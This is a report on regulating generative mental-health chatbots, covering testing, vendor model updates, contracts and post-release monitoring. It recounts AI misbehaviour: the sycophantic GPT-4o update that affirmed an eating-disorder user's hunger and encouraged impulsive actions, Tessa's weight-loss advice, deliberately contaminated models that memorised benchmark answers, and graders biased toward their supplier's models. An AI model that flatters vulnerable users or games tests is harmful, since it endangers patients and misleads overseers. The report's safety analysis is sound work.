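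Overall agreement is also the wrong measure for rare harm. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a grader that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. The manufacturer should plant known harmful replies among the test conversations and measure how many the grader catches.

A grader that catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others could then screen conversations for a clinician. Among 30,000 conversations with 30 harmful ones, it would flag about 327, including 27 of the 30. A clinician could read the flagged conversations in about 27 hours. The grader would miss three harmful conversations, so the manufacturer has to allow for misses in its upper bound on the rate of harmful conversations. If the clinician found every flagged conversation harmless, that bound would be 3 divided by 90% of 30,000, or about 0.011%.

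The grader should not come from the same supplier as the chatbot's model, since it might miss the same errors or favour its style in scoring. Wu and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing several graders, and OpenAI's models still scored highest when Anthropic's and Google's models were the graders. At a 2024 advisory meeting, FDA scientist Dr Badano said that automated evaluation needs careful oversight to avoid leakage between models.

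### Benchmark questions in the training data

A model that has seen a test's questions and answers during training can score well without being any safer. The risk is especially high with public benchmarks, because suppliers collect much of their training data from the internet. FDA's paper lists this contamination as a problem with public benchmarks, along with saturation, where most models score near the top, and poor resemblance to real patients.

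Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept 70% private. To see how contamination would look, they built two models that cheated, one given the public answers in its prompt and the other trained further on them. Both were nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main study showed such a gap. Comparing the two scores catches crude memorising, but a model that had learned from similar cases elsewhere might improve on both sets.

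The fictional manufacturer can use published benchmarks for comparison and base its release decision on private test cases. Every test message goes to the supplier of the foundation model, which could store it and train on it unless the contract forbids this. Wu and colleagues asked the companies behind the clinical search tools for connections that retained no data. The manufacturer should also keep the cases from its own developers and replace some after each round, because a team that fixes every failure on one test set gradually fits the chatbot to that set. WSGR reports that FDA is asking whether outside organisations could hold such private test sets. That would also make it harder for a manufacturer to rerun a test until it passed.

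### Clinical confirmation

FDA's paper describes five ways to confirm that a device works in clinical conditions, in rising order of rigour:

- Retrospective evaluation runs the device on messages that real patients have already sent.
- In shadow deployment, the device runs silently alongside normal care and nobody acts on its output.
- Standardised patients are trained actors who work through set situations with the device.
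- Clinician adjudication has independent clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
- A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, follows new patients who use the device.

A manufacturer may combine testing methods, and FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. It has left open how to choose endpoints and sample sizes. Giese, a partner at Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, argues that retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment will not work for conversations. A different reply changes what the user writes next, so the manufacturer cannot replay an old conversation through a new chatbot.

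His argument applies to the answering model but only partly to the mixed design. With suitable privacy safeguards, the manufacturer could run the sorting model silently beside the old classifier for a month and ask clinicians to judge a sample of the messages on which the two disagree. This would test the new model on real patients' messages before it affected anyone. The manufacturer could also run users' first questions through the answering model, because no earlier reply has influenced them, so only the later turns need actors or new patients.

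### Trials of generative chatbots

Few trials compare a generative chatbot with a scripted one, but Campellone and colleagues' trial of Woebot did. Both versions had the same features, and neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which version. About two-thirds of each group believed they had the generative one, so the blinding seems to have worked.

The trial was not designed to detect differences in benefit and was too small to do so. Its safety result is also weaker than it looks. The study team found no failures in 2,207 generated replies, but it checked them against only four rules, so the cheerful remark to the user with a hangover passed. If the replies were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.14%. But they went to at most 81 people, about 27 replies each, and if replies to the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the bound rises to about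 1.2%.

The Therabot trial provides better evidence of benefit. CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder through Meta advertisements, and assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list. The trial shows that people with clinical symptoms can improve more with a generative chatbot than while waiting. It cannot show that Therabot is better than a scripted chatbot, because no participant used one, or that it is safe unsupervised, because clinicians were checking its replies. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, said that there was "no replacement for in-person care" but that there were far too few providers.

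Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) chose more informative comparisons in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessment alone. This design can separate the effect of a specialised product from that of talking to any fluent chatbot, but with about 60 people in each group, it can detect only fairly large differences.

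Limbic's researchers tested the quality of therapy rather than its results. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports a double-blind trial, which Giese describes in detail. The trial assigned 227 people with problems such as low mood or worry to one live session with a licensed therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led the session. On a standard scale of therapists' competence, Limbic's version scored 4.5 and the language models alone scored 3.2. The human therapists also scored lower than Limbic's version.

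This is strong evidence that the software around a model matters, and the comparison with human therapists is impressive. But all the participants were volunteers who reported no risk of self-harm, and each had only one session, so the trial cannot show whether patients recover or how the product behaves in the sixth week. The method is the most useful part for the fictional manufacturer. Blinded clinicians could compare live sessions on its scripted and generative versions in the same way, using a rating scale that predates both chatbots.

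If the manufacturer wants to claim that the new version treats depression as well as the old one, it needs a larger study. Detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, the size of scripted Woebot's advantage over information alone, takes about 80 people in each group at the usual 80% power. Two working chatbots are likely to differ by much less. Ruling out a loss of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people in each group, or 780 in all, which is more than the 700 women in the Tessa trial.

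Such a trial would still provide little evidence about rare harm. If none of the 390 people using the generative version came to serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be about 0.8%, or about 77 in 10,000 users. Simulated conversations can bring the upper bound on harmful replies much lower, but only for the conversations testers thought to simulate. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that FDA's guidance on other devices already allows this, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do it.

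## Controlling updates made by vendors and model suppliers

A clean test result applies only to the version the manufacturer tested, and other companies can later change parts of the product. The fictional chatbot's generative component runs on a supplier's foundation model, perhaps through a third company's cloud service, and a charity may offer the finished product on its own website. Each can alter what users read without telling the others.

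### How a change reaches the user

Suppliers often sell a model under two kinds of name. A dated name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, refers to one fixed version. A general name, such as gpt-5-mini, is an alias for whichever version the supplier chooses. If the manufacturer's software calls the alias, the supplier can replace the model without the manufacturer changing any code. According to Hall Render, the supplier's model may determine when a chatbot refuses to answer, what content it blocks and how it formats its output, while the manufacturer may have little access to information about the model.

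A cloud company that hosts a chatbot's model can also change the chatbot's replies. Microsoft hosted the model for the generative version of Woebot and filtered its content, and a stricter filter would have changed the replies even if the model had stayed the same.

The manufacturer then passes changes on to deployers. It normally runs the chatbot on its own servers, so an update reaches every deployer's users at once, while the deployer's web page looks the same. Cass's generative feature appears to have reached Tessa this way.

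Deployers can cause drift too, even when nobody changes the software. If the charity links to the fictional chatbot from its page for teenagers, the model will receive messages from people the manufacturer never tested it with. The manufacturer may not find out unless the charity mentions it.

### Evidence that hosted models change

The best-known measurement of how vendor updates change a model's behaviour is more than three years old. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-4 therefore went from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 4.2% of the questions, and on as many as 8.2% if all the other changed answers went from wrong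 to right.

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed, so up to 14% could have gone from right to wrong. Some of these changes were probably due to chance. When the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7% for the June version. Even so, a manufacturer that compared only average scores would have seen almost no change in GPT-3.5.

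Changes in format can do as much damage as changes in knowledge. The researchers asked GPT-4 to give yes-or-no answers inside square brackets. The March version followed the instruction 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, largely because it had started to capitalise the first letter. In the fictional chatbot, the sorting model must return a label from a fixed list. If a new version returned "Medicines" where the software expected "medicines", a badly written program might treat the message as unlabelled and send the question about skipping a tablet to the answering model.

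Refusals also changed. On 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. GPT-4's refusals became shorter, going from a paragraph of explanation to a one-line apology. The shorter reply might be better for most users, but it is a poor response to someone who has just mentioned self-harm.

Chen and colleagues chose simple tasks to show that large changes can happen, so their figures are not typical rates. *ChatLog* (2023), which tested ChatGPT monthly and daily, found mostly small changes on common benchmarks, below 5% according to Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also compared two dated versions that developers could choose between, so their study shows what happens when an alias moves to a new version and provides no evidence that a pinned version changes.

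Both models are long out of date. Comparable tests of health answers from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, so a manufacturer has little evidence of how much a current model's answers are likely to shift at the next update. The best recent evidence is an incident at OpenAI.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example from Bloomberg in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

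OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detailed account of an update that made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains such updates partly by scoring the model's replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

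Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests covered questions about suicide and health but concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results and released the update.

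OpenAI then monitored the new version over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The recovery was quick, but the episode still lasted about five days, during which the fictional chatbot would have held about 8,300 conversations. A product that followed every change would have run the updated, patched and restored versions within a week, and behaved differently with each. A manufacturer that started testing on Friday would have finished after the version it was testing had been withdrawn.

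OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT. A manufacturer that used a dated version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API) should not have received the update, but one that used chatgpt-4o-latest, which has no dated versions, probably would have.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle", and its release notes contained too little information. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. These commitments are useful, but a supplier that misjudges an update will also describe it wrongly, so a manufacturer should not use release notes to decide whether to retest.

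### Version pinning and its limit

A manufacturer can prevent most supplier-made drift by pinning the model, which means calling a dated version of it. The manufacturer then decides when to change versions and can test the new one first. Pinning does not necessarily keep everything around the model unchanged, such as a cloud company's content filters, and it works only as long as the supplier keeps the old version running.

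Suppliers' notice periods vary and can change. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. An undated, apparently older Anthropic page, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months' notice and at least a year of availability after launch. After the retirement date, requests to the model fail. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them rather than rely on an email.

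OpenAI notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation. In 2026 its notices have given them about three to six months. One email, which a user posted on the company's forum under the title *Deprecation notice*, announced that a set of older models would shut down over that period. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name, according to a reply in the forum thread *Clarification needed*. In that thread a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would still work after the dated version shut down, and which model it would then point to.

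According to a possibly outdated copy of Microsoft's *Model retirements*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring generally available models on its Azure service, and retires them no sooner than 365 days after launch. For preview models, the earliest retirement date is 90 to 120 days after launch.

Suppliers also recommend replacement models, and can change those recommendations during the notice period. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI told developers that it would shut down three older image models on 1 December. Its *Deprecations* listed gpt-image-2 as the replacement for all three, but OpenAI later recommended two newer models instead for at least one of them. If the same happened with a text model, a manufacturer could spend the summer testing a replacement that the supplier no longer recommended.

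Sixty days' notice of a model's shutdown is very little for a medical device. Two clinicians working full time would need a little over six weeks to read the 3,000 simulated conversations in the sample change plan. If the manufacturer has an approved plan and the new model passes the first time, about two weeks remain for everything else. If it needs a new 510(k), and FDA takes the 85 days it took to clear UpDoc, the chatbot would lose its generative component for about ten weeks. With six months' notice, the review and clearance would finish nearly eight weeks before the shutdown.

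The manufacturer can avoid having its model retired by a supplier if it runs one with downloadable weights on its own servers. It then has to maintain the model and its filters itself, and the model will gradually fall behind newer ones. The manufacturer can also test a second supplier's model in advance, which roughly doubles the testing but lets it start a replacement without waiting for a retirement notice.

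### Contract terms that matter

According to Covington, the FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls manufacturers could use to detect and respond to suppliers' updates. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate version pinning and change notification now. The fictional manufacturer needs such terms in its contract with its supplier and in its contract with each deployer.

| Term | Supplier's contract with the manufacturer | Manufacturer's contract with the deployer |
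|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Six months before a retirement; advance notice of any change to a pinned version or its filters | Written notice of any change to what the chatbot can say, which a named person acknowledges |
| Right to refuse | The pinned version stays in place until its retirement date | The new version does not go live for this deployer until it agrees |
| Access to old versions | The old model stays available for comparison after the switch | The manufacturer keeps the last approved version ready to run |
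| Test window | Both models run side by side for at least three months | The deployer's clinicians can try the new version before users do |
| Logs | A record of the exact version behind every reply | A record of whether each reply was scripted or generated, and by which version |
| Cost of retesting | Usually the manufacturer's | The manufacturer's, unless the deployer asked for the change |

The contract also has to define what counts as a change, since a clause about "major new products" might not have covered Cass's "systems upgrade". A better definition would cover any change to the model, prompts, filters, source documents or approved replies, and any other change that lets the chatbot send text nobody approved.

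A contractual right to refuse updates would have settled the central dispute between NEDA and Cass, which was whether NEDA had permitted the upgrade. Cass would have needed NEDA's signed approval before a new version went live, and would have been in breach without it. A notice clause with an acknowledgement would have shown whether NEDA knew about the change, but not whether NEDA had permitted it, since a charity can receive a notice without having any power to object.

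Logs showing the source of each reply would have settled the argument about individual replies. Anyone who checked them could have seen within minutes whether the "healthy snacks" advice of October 2022 was scripted and, if so, who scripted it. They would also have removed the remaining doubt about the weight-loss advice.

A test window could have prevented the harm by letting the researchers ask the new version a few questions about dieting before users did. Access to the old version could have shortened the disruption, because NEDA could have gone back to the scripted Tessa after the failure instead of taking the service down.

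Who pays for retesting is probably the hardest contract term to agree on. If a clinician's time costs $100 an hour, reading the simulated conversations costs about $50,000 each time the model changes, before any other testing. Suppliers have little reason to pay, because one small medical customer brings them almost no revenue. The manufacturer therefore has to build the cost of retesting after at least one forced change every year or so into its price. NEDA paid nothing for Tessa, so a contract requiring retesting would first have had to specify a source of funding.

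Large suppliers sell on standard terms, so a small manufacturer will not be able to negotiate most of the supplier-side terms. It can, however, choose a supplier whose standard terms include dated versions and long notice. It has much more control over its contracts with deployers, and a deployer that knows what to ask for can refuse to sign without these terms.

### Who is legally responsible

In the United States, the manufacturer remains responsible for the finished device no matter who changed the model. A supplier of a general-purpose model is not the manufacturer of every device that uses it. The manufacturer can recover money from a supplier that breaks its contract, but it cannot transfer its FDA obligations to that supplier.

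Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers have lobbied FDA to hold the makers of generative devices responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that makers are best placed to evaluate their own products. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". She thinks hospitals should vet the tools they use. These arguments address how to divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the clinic, but not what the foundation-model supplier owes the manufacturer. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA is asking how to divide monitoring after release among manufacturers, clinicians, institutions and others.

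Under Article 16 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, a distributor or other company takes on the manufacturer's duties if it changes a device's intended purpose or modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance. It also takes them on if it sells the device under its own name, unless an agreement keeps the original manufacturer responsible and the label names that manufacturer.

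Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar list for high-risk systems. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
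- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The charity that offers the fictional chatbot could meet any of these conditions without writing software. It could rewrite the language model's instructions, relaunch the chatbot under its own brand, or offer an ordinary customer-service chatbot to people with depression as treatment. That last change would make the customer-service chatbot a high-risk medical device if it needed outside certification.

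When the role of provider passes to another party, the original provider is no longer responsible for that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

The list fits a supplier's update less well. When a supplier replaces the model behind an alias, the more natural reading is that it modified its own model, and that the manufacturer chose to build on an alias whose model could change. On that reading, the manufacturer remains the provider and has to deal with a modification that it did not make and may not know about. One could instead argue that the supplier is a "third party" making a substantial modification to the manufacturer's chatbot.

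Article 25(4) partly addresses this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This would give the manufacturer a legal argument for the terms in the first column of the table, though the Act does not set a notice period. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, the requirement applies to medical devices only from 2 August 2028.

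### FDA's question about third-party models

In its questions for a 2024 meeting with its advisers, FDA assumed that foundation models "will change over time" and that manufacturers might know little about their training data. Question 24 of the August 2026 discussion paper asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes that a foundation-model developer makes. Law firm Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* adds that monitoring may have to cover the foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model.

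According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering a range of controls for changes in general, from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation before the change. Prior authorisation works when the manufacturer decides the date, but if the supplier decides it, the manufacturer may have to choose between an unauthorised new model and no model at all. Any rule requiring prior authorisation would therefore need to come with either fixed replies that the manufacturer can switch back to or a supplier notice period longer than FDA's review.

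In October 2024, Innolitics asked FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud company changing a model unannounced. The fictional chatbot could hold about 1,700 conversations before the next nightly test. Waiting up to a day is much better than waiting five, but a test can only detect the kinds of change it measures. OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy, so running them every night would not have helped.

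### Master files and the incentive to disclose

FDA's other proposal is the Foundation Model Device Master File. Under the existing master file system, a company gives FDA confidential information about a component, and device makers can refer to that information in their applications with the company's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to drug regulation in an interview with MedTech Dive. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug makers that buy them, but FDA needs the information to assess the drug.

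According to Innolitics, the information FDA would like includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different patient groups, its safeguards, commitments to give notice of updates, and whether audit logs are available. Filing would be voluntary. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe and effective.

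Suppliers have little reason to take part. In Question 25, FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A capsule maker sells mainly to companies that need FDA's approval, so it would lose customers if it refused to cooperate. But a foundation-model supplier earns most of its money elsewhere, and by filing it would give a regulator a written list of its model's failures. Innolitics replies that a file could become a selling point, because suppliers that disclose more make their customers' devices easier to clear. That may happen once there are enough such devices for suppliers to compete for their makers' business.

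Even a complete file would be of limited help to the manufacturer. FDA would keep it confidential, so the manufacturer could not use it to design tests or to learn that a model performs badly for a certain group of patients. The file would also describe particular versions, so it would go out of date whenever the supplier released a new one. The supplier's commitment to give notice of updates is the most useful item in the file for controlling drift, but only if the supplier makes the same commitment to the manufacturer.

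EU law relies less on suppliers' goodwill. Article 53 of the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation for companies that build on those models and to keep it up to date, but it does not require suppliers to warn those companies before a change. Suppliers that sell in Europe should therefore have written some of this material already, so cost is a weak reason for not filing it with FDA.

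## Monitoring the chatbot after release

A good contract requires other companies to notify the manufacturer of changes they make. But the manufacturer has to monitor the chatbot in use to find out when users start asking different questions, or when a supplier makes a change it considers too small to mention.

Suppose the fictional manufacturer has released its mixed design, which handles 50,000 conversations a month. At first, about five of these contain a harmful reply, or one in 10,000. Later, the number rises to 50 a month, or one in 1,000. The manufacturer could easily miss the increase because 99.9% of conversations are still harmless.

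FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests three ways to watch a generative device. According to Innolitics, these are repeating the benchmark tests against the limits set before release, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and monitoring for drift. The manufacturer can also screen every conversation automatically and study the complaints it receives.

### Rerunning a fixed test set

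A fixed test set is best at catching changes made by a supplier, because the questions stay the same and only the chatbot can have changed. Tests with one right answer are easy enough to run every night. For example, software can check that each of the 300 test questions about medicines, diagnosis and self-harm still gets its fixed reply.

Simulated conversations cost more because a clinician or a grading model has to judge them. A run of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful reply at the new harmful-reply rate, and a 26% chance at the old rate. If the manufacturer reran the set every month and treated any harmful reply as an alarm, it would get a false alarm about every four months. It could instead follow up a harmful reply with 3,000 fresh conversations and raise the alarm only if those also contained one. False alarms would then come about every 15 months, and the new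 rate would still set off the alarm in 90% of months.

A fixed test set does not detect changes in who uses the chatbot. If teenagers start using it, the test results will stay the same. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that FDA made a similar point in an autumn 2025 request for comment, saying that static benchmarks do not effectively predict how devices behave in changing real-world conditions.

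### Reading a random sample

Clinicians could read 500 randomly chosen conversations a month, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes each. At the new rate of one harmful conversation in 1,000, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, so clinicians would see the first one after two and a half months on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing one within a month, they would have to read about 3,000 conversations, which would take 250 hours.

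Finding one case in a month would not be enough to show that the rate had risen, because there would be a 5% chance of finding one even at the old rate.

Random samples are much better for detecting common problems. If the chatbot misunderstands users in 5% of conversations, a sample of 500 will contain about 25 examples, and a rise to 10% would be obvious within a month. Clinicians may also notice problems that nobody thought to test for. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) points out that automated metrics do not easily capture the subtle cues and context that experts use in medical decisions.

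### Screening every conversation

A classifier or a second language model can screen all 50,000 conversations and pass the suspicious ones to clinicians. If it catches 80% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the others, then at the new rate it would flag 40 of the 50 harmful conversations and about 500 harmless ones. Clinicians would need 45 hours to read all 540, about as long as they would need for the random sample, but they would find 40 harmful conversations instead of an average of 0.5.

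The number of flagged conversations is a poor alarm by itself. Before the rise in harmful conversations, the screener would have flagged about 504 a month, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 22 in either direction, so an increase to 540 might go unnoticed. The number that clinicians confirm as harmful rises from four to 40, which is much easier to notice.

The screener misses ten harmful conversations a month even when it works as expected. A bigger risk is that it misses new kinds of harm, because the 80% figure comes from kinds the developers already knew about. If the chatbot starts agreeing with users that their friends are against them, a screener trained to find dangerous medical advice may flag none of those conversations. The random sample would also be slow to reveal this, so the manufacturer should keep testing the screener with planted harmful conversations of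 many kinds, as it did with the grading model before release.

The FDA asks in its discussion paper whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Innolitics, which sells such systems, says they could, provided that people audit their judgements.

### Complaints and changes in use

Complaints cost little to collect and can reveal harm that does not appear in a transcript. Andrea Downing, president of the patient group the Light Collective, told the FDA that a misfiring AI device can cause extra appointments, confusion about care and mental distress, according to MedTech Dive. She said these burdens rarely appear in traditional reports.

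Few users may complain about harmful replies. If one in 100 people who received a harmful reply complained, 50 harmful conversations a month would produce one complaint every two months. People who like a harmful reply will not complain. The manufacturer should therefore search its logs for similar replies whenever it receives a complaint, which Cass does not seem to have done for Tessa.

The manufacturer can also monitor users and topics without reading any messages, because the sorting model already labels each one. If the share of conversations about medicines doubles from 2% to 4%, the daily count rises from about 33 to 67. Chance variation is only about six to eight conversations a day, so the manufacturer should notice the change within a few days, even allowing for busier days of the week. Similar counts can track conversation length, late-night use and the websites that users come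 from.

Topic counts change quickly because topics are much more common than harmful replies. But they show only that people are using the chatbot differently, not that its replies have become worse. They also miss some changes in who is using it, since a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old may ask the same question about sleep.

### Setting the alarm

A control chart plots a count for each period and raises an alarm when the count reaches a limit. Suppose clinicians spend about an hour and a half each day reading the roughly 18 conversations the screener flags. At the old rate, they would confirm an average of four harmful conversations a month. If cases occur independently, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here two. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the mean, which gives ten.

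An unchanged chatbot would reach ten confirmed cases in a month by chance about once in ten years. At the new rate, clinicians would confirm about 40 cases in the first full month, so the alarm would almost certainly go off. But the manufacturer would not check until the end of the month, after about 50 harmful conversations.

A daily chart is faster. The average number of confirmed cases a day would rise from 0.13 to 1.33. An alarm set at two cases in a day would detect the rise in 2.6 days on average, but there would be a false alarm every four months. With the alarm set at three, there would be less than one false alarm in seven years, but detecting the rise would take 6.6 days on average.

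The daily chart ignores what happened on previous days. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score instead:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of cases that clinicians confirmed on day *t*, and *k* is an allowance that the manufacturer subtracts every day. The best allowance for detecting a rise from a daily average of λ₀ to λ₁ is (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀). For the fictional chatbot this is 1.2 / ln 10, or about 0.5. The score tends to fall back to zero when the daily average is λ₀ and to climb when it is λ₁.

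Suppose clinicians confirm one case on Monday, none on Tuesday, two on Wednesday, one on Thursday and two on Friday. The scores are 0.5, 0, 1.5, 2 and 3.5. If the limit is three, the alarm goes off on Friday, although no day had three cases. The table gives the averages for three limits.

| Alarm when the score reaches | Time between false alarms | Delay after the rise | Harmful conversations during the delay |
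|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 months | 3.1 days | 5 |
| 3 | 9 years | 4.3 days | 7 |
| 4 | More than 80 years | 5.5 days | 9 |

A limit of three does better on both measures than the daily chart's limit of three. The manufacturer could reasonably choose a limit of two and accept one false alarm a year if each takes only a day to investigate. Three is more sensible if an alarm automatically switches off the generative component, which interrupts the service for thousands of people.

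The test is much slower to detect small changes. With a limit of three, it would take about seven months to detect that the rate had doubled to two in 10,000, so the manufacturer would need a second chart with a smaller allowance. The calculations also depend on knowing the original rate. Testing before release usually gives only an upper bound, so clinicians would have to read more conversations in the first few months to establish a baseline.

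### Privacy limits on reading conversations

Screening and sampling both involve reading what people with depression have written in confidence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers use under laws that protect the quality and safety of medical devices, which fits the surveillance duties in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The manufacturer must still use no more data than it needs, so counting topic labels is preferable to reading conversations, and reading only flagged conversations is preferable to reading all of them.

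HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors. It lets them share patient information with a device manufacturer for safety monitoring. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is often outside HIPAA, though the Federal Trade Commission can act if the company breaks its privacy promises.

A conversation can still identify a user after her name is removed if she has described her job, her town and her divorce. The manufacturer can limit who reads conversations, record each access and delete the text after a fixed time. But if it deletes conversations after 30 days, it cannot check older ones to find out when a slowly growing problem began.

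Letting users refuse human review also weakens the monitoring. If 30% refused, confirmed cases at the higher rate would fall from 40 to 28 a month. The people who refuse may be those who discuss the most sensitive subjects.

Testing with simulated users avoids some of these problems. Two speakers from MIT told FDA's advisers in November 2025 that their safety tests rely on simulated users and need no patient data. But like a fixed test set, such tests cannot show how real users have changed.

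The manufacturer also has to decide what reviewers should do when they find someone in danger. Therabot's clinicians could step in during the trial because the team monitored messages in near real time. A clinician who reads a suicidal message in a monthly sample may be two weeks too late to help.

### Incident reports that the law requires

Under US rules (21 CFR Part 803), a manufacturer must report a death or serious injury when information reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to it. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. A generated reply telling someone to stop an antidepressant could count as a malfunction, because the chatbot did not perform as intended, and so could be reportable even if the user ignored it.

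The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers serious incidents that directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. Great Britain's similar surveillance rules took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover devices with a UK or EU mark and require each manufacturer to have a surveillance plan.

| Event | United States | EU and Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
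| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | 2 days |
| Death, or unexpected serious deterioration in health | 30 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 30 days | 15 days |
| Significant rise in less serious incidents | No separate report | Trend report |

These deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, but under the EU rules it should report immediately once it has established that a link with the device is reasonably possible.

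Trend reporting is the closest device law comes to requiring a control chart. Under Article 88 of the MDR, a manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the benefit-risk balance. The manufacturer chooses the statistical method and the observation period and writes them into its surveillance plan. The fictional manufacturer could name the cumulative-sum test there. It could also choose a method that rarely raises an alarm, so the notified body should check the expected delay in detecting a change as well as the false-alarm rate.

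US law has no equivalent trend report, but under the five-day rule a manufacturer may learn from trend analysis that it needs to act. An alarm on the chart could therefore start the five-day deadline.

### Why harm from words is rarely reported

Reporting rules work best when somebody can see that a device has failed. A patient whose infusion pump stops can usually tell a nurse what happened, but a chatbot user may never realise that fluent, sympathetic advice was bad.

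It is also hard to link harm to a chatbot's reply. Suppose someone with depression skips several tablets after talking to the chatbot and goes to hospital three weeks later. The illness, the missed tablets and events at home could all have contributed. Legally, it is enough that the device may have contributed, but a doctor who does not know about the chatbot cannot raise the possibility. If the user dies, the family may have no access to the conversation.

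Much of the harm a health chatbot can cause does not count as serious in law. It might lead someone to put off seeing a therapist for six months, or leave them feeling worse for a week. Neither is clearly a serious injury under the US definition, which covers threats to life, permanent damage and injuries that need medical treatment to prevent permanent damage.

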